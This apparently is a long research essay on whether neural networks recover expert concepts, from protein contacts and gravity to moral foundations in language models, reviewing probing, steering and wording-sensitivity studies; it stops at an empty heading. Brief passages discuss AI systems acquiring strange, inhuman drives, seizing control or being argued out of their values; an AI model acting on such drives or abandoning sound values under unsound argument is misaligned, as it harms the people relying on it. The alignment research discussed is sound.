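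Cheng and Zhang argue that larger models make the problem worse, because the correlation with A and T content rises from 0.78 in HyenaDNA to 0.96 in Evo 2. Those models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. Running both tests on all three sizes of Evo 2 would be more informative, but Lee could not afford to test the 40-billion-parameter version. Cheng and Zhang would be wrong if the larger versions were more sensitive to position.

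The most plausible explanation so far is that training rewards models too little for learning regulatory rules, since models trained mainly on the DNA just before genes do link promoter elements. But Nagai and colleagues caution that nobody has rigorously shown how much this kind of selective training helps. Arc Institute describes Evo2HiC, an adaptation that learns from measured contacts between parts of the genome and predicts folding better than earlier models. This fits the explanation because training on those contacts directly rewards learning how DNA folds.

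Moral judgements also depend on arrangement. "The guard lied to the prisoner to save the child" and "The guard lied to the child to save the prisoner" contain the same words but may call for different judgements. A language model that responded mainly to words such as "lied" and "save" could do well on ordinary examples and still confuse who wronged whom. Swapping the roles while keeping the words would test for this, as moving the UP element does for promoters.

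## What separates recovery from failure, and how far it carries over to values

The table puts the four questions to the six scientific cases.

| Concept | Decodable? | Does its structure match the experts' concept? | Does it survive changes that should not matter? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acid similarity | Yes | Mostly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Protein contacts | Yes | Mostly, in familiar protein families | No | Probably |
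| Elements and molecules | Yes | Mostly, for the elements | Often not, when the notation changes | Indirect evidence only |
| Gravitational force | Yes, best with a short history | In a few designs | No, in the models tested | Not shown |
| Energy | Usually | Not reliably | It drifts in generated motion | Only if the output depends on it |
| Genes and their regulation | Yes, for genes and motifs | For local patterns, not for arrangement | It varies between genomes | Little evidence |

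Every concept here is decodable from at least some models, so decodability cannot explain why some cases look like successes and others like failures. No concept clearly succeeds on all four questions. Amino acid similarity has the cleanest record, but researchers have also tested it the least.

### Conditions that favour recovery

Comparing the six cases proves little because they differ in so many ways. Pairs of results in which most things stayed the same are more informative, and they suggest four conditions for recovery.

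Recovery is easier when the concept summarises statistics that are present in the training data. Protein models match BLOSUM62, which is calculated from sequences, better than they seem to match the oiliness and volume of amino acids, which are not recorded in sequences. Simulated orbits contained almost no information about the masses of light planets, so no network could have learned those masses from them. The orbits did contain enough information to work out how gravity weakens with distance, but the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained still did not learn this.

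Training also has to reward the concept. The clearest evidence is the simulated wave, where energy was easy to decode only from the network trained on a target that depends on it. Liao and Cao also tested networks that read a window of past states, including a transformer. Energy was decodable with an *R*² of 0.98, but overwriting it had almost no effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of +0.02). For an output that depends on energy, by contrast, the transformer's correlation was +0.70. So transformers, the design behind most language models, can also encode a quantity without using it.

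A third condition is that no easier substitute predicts as well. The orbit models learned ellipses instead of forces, and some DNA models seem to have learned letter frequencies instead of promoter rules. Some substitutes are only a stage in training. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to combine ready-made terms, such as ω² and cos θ, into a formula for a pendulum's energy, and gave it the true energy at the start of each trajectory. After a short training run, the formula consisted mostly of the ω² term, which accounts for the energy of motion but not height. It still reached an *R*² of 0.78. With twice as many passes through the data and 50 times as many trajectories, the network added the missing term and reached 0.9998.

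Further training can correct a formula that ignores height, because the formula makes errors on many swings. But an ellipse always fits a lone planet's orbit, so no amount of data about lone planets will lead a network to replace ellipses with forces.

Finally, the learner's design has to favour the concept. Vafa and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves along a line of five positions. For example, an agent that starts at position 1 and moves right, right and left ends at position 2. The networks received only a list of moves (left, right or stay) and learned to predict the next one. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the networks differed when the researchers trained them further on small tasks that depended on the position. An LSTM, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, scored 0.78 for giving the same answer at the same position and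 0.92 for separating different positions. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. A running summary is well suited to tracking a position, while a transformer can look back over all the moves and so has less need of a summary.

Building in more structure also helps, though less reliably when the data are noisy. In the energy study, a network designed to split energy into a part that depends on speed and a part that depends on position reached an *R*² of at least 0.9999 on all three systems, slightly above the unconstrained network. When Bukowski and colleagues added 1% noise to the data, the unconstrained network did better on two of the three.

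These conditions come from results that were already known, so they need testing on new cases. They also overlap, since a substitute that is easy for one design may be hard for another. Meeting them only makes recovery likely within the range of the training data. Contacts meet all four conditions reasonably well for the models that fill in blanks, but those models still fail when someone renames the amino acids, because their training included no such renaming.

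### Selection effects and the controls for them

Researchers look for concepts they already have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes for force and for the ellipse need a target that someone has specified in advance. If a network organised orbits around a quantity no physicist has named, these probes would miss it. The published evidence may therefore overstate how prominent human concepts are inside models.

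Testing many components also raises the chance of a false match. ProtBert, one of the five protein models in *BERTology Meets Biology*, has 480 attention heads. If Vig and colleagues had tested each head at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced about 24 apparent matches for any concept. They corrected for this by dividing the threshold by the number of heads, which lowered it to about 0.0001 for ProtBert. They also ignored heads with fewer than 100 strong attention links, and compared the rest with the concept's background frequency and with shuffled attention. These checks make chance a poor explanation for the contact heads.

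These controls don't show which concept a head has matched. One TapeBert head puts 64% of its attention on sites that cells chemically modify after building the protein, which make up only 0.8% of positions. It also attends strongly to binding sites and to cysteine. A researcher who had tested only one of these concepts could have reported that the head tracks that concept.

Sparse autoencoders involve far more comparisons. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, or about 4.4 million pairs in each layer. They required every match to hold up on a second set of proteins, which removed most chance matches, and comparison with the scrambled network showed that the rest depended on training. Because they used a fixed list of concepts, they could also count the misses. In the best layer, about two-thirds of the concepts had no matching feature.

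A score that suggests partial recovery can mean very little when compared with an untrained network's score. Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on Othello games, and it scored 0.70 for giving the same answer on the same board. A transformer that had never seen a game scored 0.71. The untrained transformer was also better at separating different boards, scoring 0.84 against the trained one's 0.62. Training did make the other four kinds of network more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that training on games is useless.

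The equivalent controls for interventions are random edits of the same size and probes fitted to shuffled labels. Liao and Cao treat a result as void unless both have almost no effect. When researchers report the best score from any layer, as Liu and colleagues did for force, that score will be somewhat too high, but comparing two models scored the same way is still informative.

Controls within a study cannot account for results that other people never published. Failures are now published, especially when they contradict a popular claim, as with orbits and promoters. This makes the record more balanced, but we still cannot use it to estimate how often models recover concepts in general. The best remedy is to choose the concepts, tests and passing scores before looking inside a model, and then to report every result. For a language model, the chosen concepts should include non-moral categories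 that are about as common and complicated as the moral ones. If a probe finds "things that happen on Tuesdays" as easily as "betrayal", finding "betrayal" is weak evidence that the model has learned a moral concept.

### Why text might teach values

People write about right and wrong in novels, court rulings, advice columns and complaints about their neighbours. A language model can therefore learn from writing about moral concepts, much as Word2vec learned about the elements from chemists' writing. An orbit model, by contrast, would have to infer a force from raw data.

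The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses this point against a pessimistic argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect current methods to produce AI systems with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, and compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who spread their genes, but it could not make people care about spreading genes as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith replies that language models plausibly learn very early, from human text, what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean, so later training could attach a system's motives to these concepts. He thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, but still finds it quite plausible that they will turn out strange.

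Predicting people also requires some knowledge of what they value. Suppose a nurse in a story discovers that a colleague has been stealing painkillers from patients. To predict the next page, it helps to know that stealing from the sick is worse than stealing pens, that the nurse may feel torn between the patients and a friend, and that the colleague will probably have an excuse ready. A model that had learned none of this would often mispredict what the characters say.

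So the statistics are in the data, and training rewards the concepts at least some of the time. We don't know whether a transformer's design favours them. The most doubtful condition is that no easier substitute predicts as well as the concepts do.

### Learning from moral talk

One objection is that a model which learns how people talk about right and wrong has not rediscovered anything. As with Word2vec and the elements, finding a concept of harm inside the model would be very weak evidence that harm is a natural abstraction.

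Alignment depends on whether a model's concept extends beyond the phrases it learned from, not on whether the model discovered the concept independently. Children also learn the word "unfair" from other people, and we accept that a child has the concept if she can say what is unfair about a game she has never played before.

Anyone who relies on this reply can no longer cite the successes of most of the protein, DNA and physics models as evidence about values, because those models had no expert discussion to copy. The models' failures remain relevant, because a model can rely on familiar wording whether or not that wording contains moral terms.

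Researchers could separate the two sources by removing moral vocabulary and explicit judgements from a training corpus, leaving only descriptions of what people did and how others reacted. If a model trained on this text still grouped cruel acts together and separated them from merely unpleasant ones, it would have done something much closer to what Atom2Vec did with chemical formulas.

### Disagreement and the number of moralities

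People and cultures disagree about morality far more than about trees. One commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis expects it to hold for most concepts but fail for morality. The commenter's reason is that there are infinitely many valid moralities, while even a weak version of the hypothesis requires a limited number of good concepts.

A model can recover an expert concept even when there are infinitely many candidates. A pendulum has infinitely many conserved quantities, but networks still learned energy when their training included the true energy of every trajectory. Human text similarly contains the judgements of people who use particular moral concepts, not a sample of every possible morality.

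It is a bigger problem if moralities shade into one another. A learner could track a spinning gear's speed and temperature, or any of a continuous range of mixtures of the two, such as the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature. The hypothesis is that nearly all real learners will settle on speed and temperature themselves. With moral trade-offs, there may be no such natural options for learners to settle on.

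Suppose two communities judge whether someone should report a friend's theft. Both agree that reporting scores +6 for fairness and −5 for loyalty. If a community gives fairness the weight *w* and loyalty the weight 1 − *w*, its overall judgement is

6*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 11*w* − 5

which is positive when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. A community with a weight of 0.44 will condemn the report and one with 0.46 will approve of it. Nothing in the world marks 0.45 as special, and a learner has no reason to prefer one weight to another until it knows whose judgement it is predicting.

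The best reply is that the two communities in the example share the same concepts of fairness and loyalty, and even agree about how far the act serves each one. Another commenter compared norms to a menu, saying the hypothesis might determine what is on the menu without determining what anyone should order. A language model has to predict writers from both communities, so it would benefit from storing the shared concepts once and each group's weights separately. It would then represent the disagreement as a difference in weights.

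The reply works only if the concepts are shared. If "fair" means equal shares in one culture and shares according to rank in another, different weights on a common set of concepts will not capture the difference. Even a perfect representation of every community's weights would not determine which weights an AI system should act on.

The theory behind the hypothesis gives little help with this. Some of its main results concern what information survives over unlimited distances, but critics point out that most useful concepts work over limited ones. The speed of a gear matters to someone across the room but not to someone in another galaxy. Similarly, one villager's moral views provide information about a neighbour's, including local customs, but much less about those of someone on another continent, and the theory does not specify which distance to use in defining "wrong".

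It also depends on how one divides the world into parts. Imagine two particles that are usually on the same side of a line, so that each one's position provides information about the other's. If we instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, those two numbers may provide no information about each other. Wentworth answers that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. That answer is reasonable for gears and particles, but it is harder to see how we could use it to decide whether the relevant parts of moral life are individuals, families or cultures.

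### Nothing to measure against

A biologist who doubts a predicted contact can measure the distance between the two amino acids. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models agreed closely about unfamiliar molecules, but a similar check, against calculated energies, showed that nearly all the models were wrong. If several language models agreed about an unfamiliar moral problem, we could check their answers only against people's judgements, because there would be no independent measurement.

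Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that being easy to measure does not make human preferences the right target for alignment. Preferences are an attractive target because social scientists have good methods for measuring them and engineers can train systems to match them. But some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor enough that AI aligned with human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

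Evolutionary debunking arguments go further and cast doubt on whether human values are justified at all. Dale and Saad illustrate them with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you were given this pill, your belief may still be true by luck, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Natural selection may have worked like the pill, by giving people whatever values helped them reproduce. Some versions apply only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring our own species. Others apply to all moral values, on the grounds that knowing moral truths would not have helped anyone reproduce.

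These arguments are very controversial. Dale and Saad note that a general argument against most of our beliefs may give us more reason to reject the argument than the beliefs. But even the narrower versions suggest that a model could match the human concept perfectly and copy a human mistake, which is hard to rule out. The scientific cases would lead us to expect this, since Stepurko and Laulainen's probes reproduced the error in the quantum calculations that supplied their data.

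The best reply is that a faithful representation only has to match the *human* concept, and human judgements are the right evidence for that. Similarly, BLOSUM62 records which amino acid replacements have lasted, not some deeper truth about which amino acids are alike, and researchers can still check whether a model matches it. Some philosophers also think that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On their view, human judgements are part of what makes moral claims true, though someone would still have to say whose judgements count and how to combine them.

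The reply succeeds but narrows the claim. Researchers can test whether a language model has recovered what people mean by "harm", but those tests cannot show whether people are right about what is harmful.

### Approval as a substitute for goodness

Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves because they were trained to predict moves. A language model could likewise group acts by whether people would approve of them. For most acts that people write about, that grouping would match one based on a concept of goodness.

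Whether the substitute would last depends on whether it ever makes the model worse at predicting its training data. There is a good case that it does, because human writing describes many people who did what was popular and wrong, or right and unpopular: a respected slaveholder in a modern history book, a cheat whom everyone admires until the final chapter, an employee whose colleagues shun her for reporting a fraud. A model that treated "people approved" and "it was right" as the same thing would predict these texts badly. In this respect approval resembles the energy formula that ignored height, an error that longer training corrected.

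But a more refined substitute for goodness would fit all these examples. In each case somebody eventually disapproves of the wrong, even if only the author, so a model could predict the text by tracking what thoughtful people approve of in the end. Where nobody has yet recognised a wrong, text cannot distinguish this substitute from goodness, just as data on a lone planet cannot rule out the ellipse.

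Another of Carlsmith's essays, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives reasons to think this matters in practice. People revise their moral practices as well as extending them to new cases, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides that it is wrong. A world transformed by AI will probably differ from ours in many ways, so people will have to extend their concepts to it, and they will probably want AI's help. A model that had learned only what people have approved of so far would be least reliable at this task. Researchers couldn't simply mark its answers right or wrong, because humans would be unsure about the same cases.

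### How exact the concept has to be

The scientific models rarely matched the experts exactly. How much this matters for values depends on how much damage a small error can do. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that it can do a great deal. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so repeats the single best experience it can find until the end of time.

Yudkowsky does not think the usefulness of variety would lead a powerful mind to develop boredom. A diner who wants only the best possible meals will try new restaurants for as long as the search is likely to turn up something better, and then order the same dish every night for the rest of her life. Most people would find this unbearable, because they want some novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky regards this wish as an accident of human evolution and concludes that human values do not appear in all possible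 minds. If he is right, the unique version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is false for values.

Language models learn from the writing of people who get bored, so they are not an arbitrary sample of possible minds. Even so, the example shows the problem with relying on average scores. A model could agree with people on 99 of 100 moral questions and get the only one about endless repetition wrong. Writers also have little reason to state values that every reader shares, so few texts explain that it would be bad to relive one pleasant afternoon for a billion years.

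Carlsmith agrees that an enormously powerful AI pursuing its own long-term goals would create a world of almost no value to humans if its values were slightly wrong. He also doubts that current methods could make such a system safe. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize control. The concepts behind these refusals can be quite rough, provided they rule out dangerous actions in the situations the system encounters. Image classifiers, for example, are reliable enough for many purposes even though they mislabel some altered pictures that no human would get wrong.

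The protein models support both sides. ESM-2's failure on renamed amino acids makes no difference to a biologist who studies only natural proteins, which fits Carlsmith's view that a model needs to work only on the inputs it will face. But the biologist knows in advance what those inputs are, while the developers of a general-purpose AI system do not. Carlsmith also says that the stranger a system's concepts are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply to a new case. He and Yudkowsky agree that a system can know what a value is without caring about it, so even a system with an exact concept of a value might not act on it.

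### Predictions for language models

If the conditions for recovery apply to text as they do to scientific data, they lead to four predictions.

1. Broad moral categories should become decodable early in training. Distinctions such as harmful against harmless affect the wording of a vast number of passages, so a model gains from them quickly. A fair test has to include texts that are unpleasant but involve no wrongdoing, such as a description of a painful illness, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting gloomy words. The prediction fails if these categories appear only after developers train the model on people's ratings.

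2. The finer structure of moral concepts should follow the training text more closely than any moral theory. A philosopher may treat breaking a promise as a close relative of lying. If most of the writing about broken promises concerns love affairs and elections, a model may put them nearer to infidelity and politics. Models trained on text from different communities should also arrange the same concepts differently. It would count against this prediction if they all converged on one arrangement that fitted a theory better than it fitted the word statistics of their own training text.

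3. Moral judgements should become less reliable under unusual framings, such as invented words, reversed roles or dry technical language. Larger models should improve more on ordinary rewording than on unfamiliar vocabulary, since larger versions of ESM-2 coped better with swaps between similar amino acids but not with random renaming. The weakness may be much smaller in language models, because a prompt can define the new words and ESM-2 had no way to receive such a definition. A philosophical argument is another kind of unusual framing. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system might change its values in response to a debunking argument even if the argument is unsound. Doubts about whether cruelty is really wrong should not change which acts a model classifies as cruel.

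4. Whether a model uses a moral concept should depend on what its training rewards. Changing the concept inside a model trained only on text should affect moral verdicts more than it affects what a character does next or how the model carries out a practical task. Researchers should not measure the effect by counting moral words. An edit that simply makes the word "cruel" more likely could be as uninformative as the momentum edits in Liao and Cao's networks. They should also test every layer, because the layers where a concept is easiest to decode may not be the ones with the most influence, as with the video models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. The prediction fails if editing a moral concept reliably changes a model's choices in tasks where its training never rewarded moral judgement.

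## Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers looking for moral concepts inside a language model first need a list of them, and many use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. The theory holds that moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. For example, laughing at a disabled stranger violates care, and cheating at cards, fairness.

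The theory also predicts that the foundations form two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups. Cross-cultural surveys have supported this grouping, and it helps predict people's political views. Researchers can compare a model with this structure, much as they can use BLOSUM62 for amino acids, although psychologists dispute the grouping.

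### Moral axes in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for all the foundations except liberty in 14 models. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were chat versions of them, made by further training. All 14 had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from Meta, Mistral or the Chinese company Alibaba.

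The researchers started from a standard set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a play. They used a language model to write more, for a total of about 200 scenes per moral foundation and another 200 that only break a social convention. To find the axis for care at a given layer, they averaged the activations at the end of each care scene and subtracted the average for the convention scenes.

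They then tested the axes on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A post's score is *v·h*, where *v* is the axis and *h* is the post's activations. With a good care axis, posts about care should score higher than non-moral posts. In all seven base models, the axes for all five foundations passed this test at their best layer. This supports the prediction that broad moral categories become decodable before developers train a model on people's ratings.

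The separation was small, however. Given a random authority post and a random non-moral post, the typical base model scores the authority post higher about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest, at 56%. These figures are slightly inflated because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer for each foundation using the same posts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the axes pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers. The test was demanding, though, because the axes came from short invented scenes and had to work on ordinary people's posts.

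Sparse autoencoders revealed some finer concepts in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where some features respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Another language model proposed the features' descriptions, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of them. Some of the labels still look doubtful. For example, one feature labeled "authority" responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". The researchers could not confidently match any feature to loyalty.

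Yu and colleagues also steered each model along the axes while it answered a questionnaire about the moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. But the researchers picked the layer with the strongest response in the expected direction. Weak steering in almost any direction will change a model's output roughly in proportion to the steering's strength, and with dozens of layers, at least one is likely to move the answers in the expected direction.

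A second steering test is more convincing because the researchers chose the layer using only the first questionnaire. They pushed the models towards care and away from authority, then gave them a different questionnaire about general values. Psychologists would expect this push to raise the score for benevolence, for example, and lower the scores for tradition and conformity. The scores moved as expected in 64 of 84 cases, compared with about half by chance, although some scores overlap. Stated political views moved as expected in only 4 of 14 models. These results suggest the axes can influence answers about values, but not that models act on them in other tasks.

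### Six directions in small open models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied fewer models but used more carefully matched sentences. The three models were all base models from the research institute Ai2. Two were ordinary transformers with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the third activates only part of its network for each token.

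Each of the six foundations had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones, then tested it on the other 8. At the layer where it did best, each probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly, but with so few sentences the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

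In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probes were almost as accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning. Individual words may therefore be enough to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones. A probe that detects words such as "betrayed" would pass this test without showing that the model has a concept of betrayal.

The probes could also be accurate if the model had a single detector for anything moral rather than six moral concepts, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions that the six probes had found. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smaller model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

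One way to picture this is to suppose that each direction *w* combines a part *m* that all six share with a part *u* of its own:

*w* = √0.26 *m* + √0.74 *u*

If *m* and the six versions of *u* are all at right angles to one another and have length 1, the cosine between any two of the moral directions is exactly 0.26. The shared part then accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the part specific to the foundation accounts for 74%. So the model represents the foundations as distinct but partly overlapping.

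For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and topic. The average cosine between their directions was 0.013, which means they were nearly perpendicular on average. This suggests that the method alone does not explain what the moral directions have in common. But the foundations are all kinds of moral concern, while tense and topic have little to do with each other. A set of related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness, would be a better comparison because they might share a direction too.

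The shared part might also be emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are usually more upsetting than the neutral sentences they are paired with. One of the non-moral probes detected sentiment, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a single probe cannot rule out this explanation and did not run the full comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences. Testing the prediction about broad moral categories requires this kind of control, so the results so far only partly support the prediction.

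Ai2 also publishes copies of the smaller model saved early in its training, which made it possible to see when the structure appeared.

| Training step | Average accuracy of the probes | Average cosine between the six directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.29 |

The untrained network scored about as well as guessing, so the later accuracy comes from training. Accuracy and the arrangement of the concepts, as measured by the cosine, developed almost together. By step 1,000, accuracy had made 48% of its eventual gain and the cosine 43%. By step 2,000, accuracy had made 78% and the cosine 89%. Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless concludes that the arrangement forms well before accuracy levels off.

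### How stable the directions are

Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes for invariance by training them on short statements and then applying them to brief stories. The probes for authority and loyalty did little better than guessing when they classified individual stories as moral or neutral. But when each moral story was compared with its neutral counterpart, the moral one scored higher more than 95% of the time for every foundation. The change of style had shifted moral and neutral scores together without erasing the difference between them. A probe used to monitor a chatbot would therefore need recalibrating for each kind of text.

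The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to calculate them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them in the 7-billion-parameter model using 30 scenes, five per foundation, that psychologists had written and tested. Each foundation's new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its original one. By the same method, the original directions for different foundations had an average cosine of about 0.41 with each other. The original "care" direction was therefore less similar to the new "care" direction than it typically was to the original directions for other foundations. Estimates from so few scenes are noisy, which would lower the cosines between sets. Still, the result is weak evidence that the probes have found one stable concept of care.

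The same problem affects the study's findings on moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 scenarios that each set two moral foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. A probe for each of the 15 kinds of dilemma gave 15 more directions. If a model represented a dilemma only as a combination of its two foundations, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely in the plane defined by the two foundations' directions.

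On average, 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. The model therefore seems to represent a dilemma partly through the foundations involved. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88% as a representation of the moral conflict itself, but also suggests that much of it reflects the difference between telling a story and making a statement. Noise in the probes would also contribute to the 88%. A cosine of 0.21 corresponds to an overlap of 4% (0.21²), so two directions for the same foundation can overlap less than a dilemma overlaps with its components.

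All three models came from one developer and had broadly similar training data. Claude wrote the sentences from handwritten examples, so the probes partly test whether one language model can recognise what another produces as a typical case of loyalty. The only check on this is the 30 scenes that psychologists wrote, and they matched Claude's sentences only loosely.

### Whether the model or the theory is wrong

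Neither study found the theory's split between protecting individuals and binding groups. At one middle layer of the smaller Ai2 model, pairs of directions on the same side of the split had an average cosine of 0.265, and pairs on opposite sides averaged 0.260. The most consistent pair across layers was care and sanctity, which the theory puts on opposite sides. Reblitz-Richardson suggests both are about protecting something vulnerable.

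The statistical test could not have confirmed the split, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's division had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10, above the usual limit of 1 in 20. In the smaller model, the division never ranked higher than fourth, so it doesn't seem to have come close to fitting best, though a weak version of the split remains possible.

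Yu and colleagues measured how well the axes separated each pair of foundations. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But sanctity stood apart from the others in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

This would count against the models if psychologists agreed on the split, but they do not. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of several cultures by Mohammad Atari and others, which found that the relationships between the foundations vary between societies and that no single grouping holds everywhere. In some non-Western samples, fairness is not consistently close to care. Atari and his colleagues also divide fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (rewards according to contribution).

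Other psychologists reject the list. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgements are mostly based on perceived harm. The theory of morality as cooperation divides morality into seven domains, based on the problems people face when they work together. A model that matched one of these theories perfectly would conflict with the others.

Another reason the mismatch may count against neither side is that surveys and probes measure different things. Surveys support the split because people who care strongly about loyalty also tend to care about authority. Probes measure whether a model represents sentences about loyalty and authority in similar ways. People can hold two values together even if sentences about those values differ, just as people who enjoy opera may also tend to enjoy wine, though reviews of the two read differently. The second steering test is closer to what the surveys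 measure because it checked whether changing one value changed others, and in that test the models often behaved as psychologists would expect.

For similar reasons, the probing results cannot settle the dispute between psychologists. Yu and colleagues present the separate axes as evidence for several foundations over a single concern with harm, but they built one axis for each of the five foundations, so they were bound to get five. The axes can distinguish posts about loyalty from posts about care, which shows that the topics differ. Schein and Gray could accept that and still argue that people condemn both betrayal and neglect because someone gets hurt.

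Chemists also have competing definitions of a bond, but they can calculate each one and see which a model matches. Researchers could do something similar with moral concepts by asking people in several countries to judge how alike pairs of wrongs are, then checking whether a model's arrangement of those wrongs falls within the range of human answers. The human answers would form a table much like BLOSUM62, based on evidence instead of a theory's predictions.

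The same table would help test the prediction that the finer structure of moral concepts follows the training text more closely than any theory. The studies found that the models do not follow Moral Foundations Theory closely, which supports part of the prediction. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement of moral concepts to the statistics of the training text but did not compare the two. Researchers could make that comparison with the Ai2 models, whose training data is public.

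### Changes in wording and instructions

The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was to blame, provides good material for testing whether moral judgements are invariant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 of its posts and had a language model rewrite each one in several ways. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge every version. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or nobody was at fault, or that there was not enough information.

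| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view, without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to choose a verdict | 55.0% |

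Small edits changed the models' judgments no more than running the same prompt again. Changing the point of view made about three times as much difference, even though the events stayed the same. In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and he ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

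Some of these changes may be relevant. A person who insists on their innocence may be hiding something, and readers may reasonably trust a narrator less than an outside observer. The rewritten first-person posts also ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. Someone can be partly at fault without being an asshole, so the models may have been answering a slightly different question. This would help explain why they spread blame more evenly after the change.

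The figures for changed instructions are not directly comparable with those for changed stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter most, but they tested changes to instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts. In ordinary use, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and these changed just 8.9% of the time when the story did. The smaller sample therefore contains a larger share of unstable cases. The 55% is also uncertain because another language model turned free-form advice into a verdict, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

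Models trained to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Agreement was lower on cases where the models checked their answers more, probably because they check more when a case is difficult.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of the question, and that nobody has established whether models are more sensitive to these changes than people are. Without a human baseline for the same posts, a change in a quarter of the verdicts does not show that a model's concept of blame is worse than ours.

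A model can also become more consistent without judging better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model was given each side's account of the same conflict, it still agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, reducing verdicts that changed with the order to 2.1% and agreement with both narrators to 26.8%. The failure is therefore partly in how the model applies what it has learned.

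An invariance test needs to be paired with a test in which the meaning changes. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that such figures can mislead, and tests this by changing a few words in a scenario to give it a quite different meaning. A model that relies on familiar wording would barely change its rating, while people would change theirs a great deal.

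These findings partly support the prediction that moral judgements become less reliable under unusual framings. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than irrelevant edits, which had little, but a change of narrator is still fairly ordinary. None of these studies used invented words with definitions, which would be the closest equivalent to renaming the amino acids.

### Agreement between models

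The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that models with different training will form similar concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used stories to find directions for 1,036 concepts in each of three models, then compared the cosines between concepts, about 536,000 pairs per model. Families of related concepts were about equally cohesive in all three models, with far higher cosines than random groups of the same size. But every model received the same stories, so part of the agreement may come from the stories.

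Models agree less about particular cases. In the Reddit study, any two of the four models gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of cases. Each model agreed with itself much more often when it received the same post again. Models can evidently arrange moral concepts in similar ways but still weigh them differently or interpret the events differently.

### Languages and cultures

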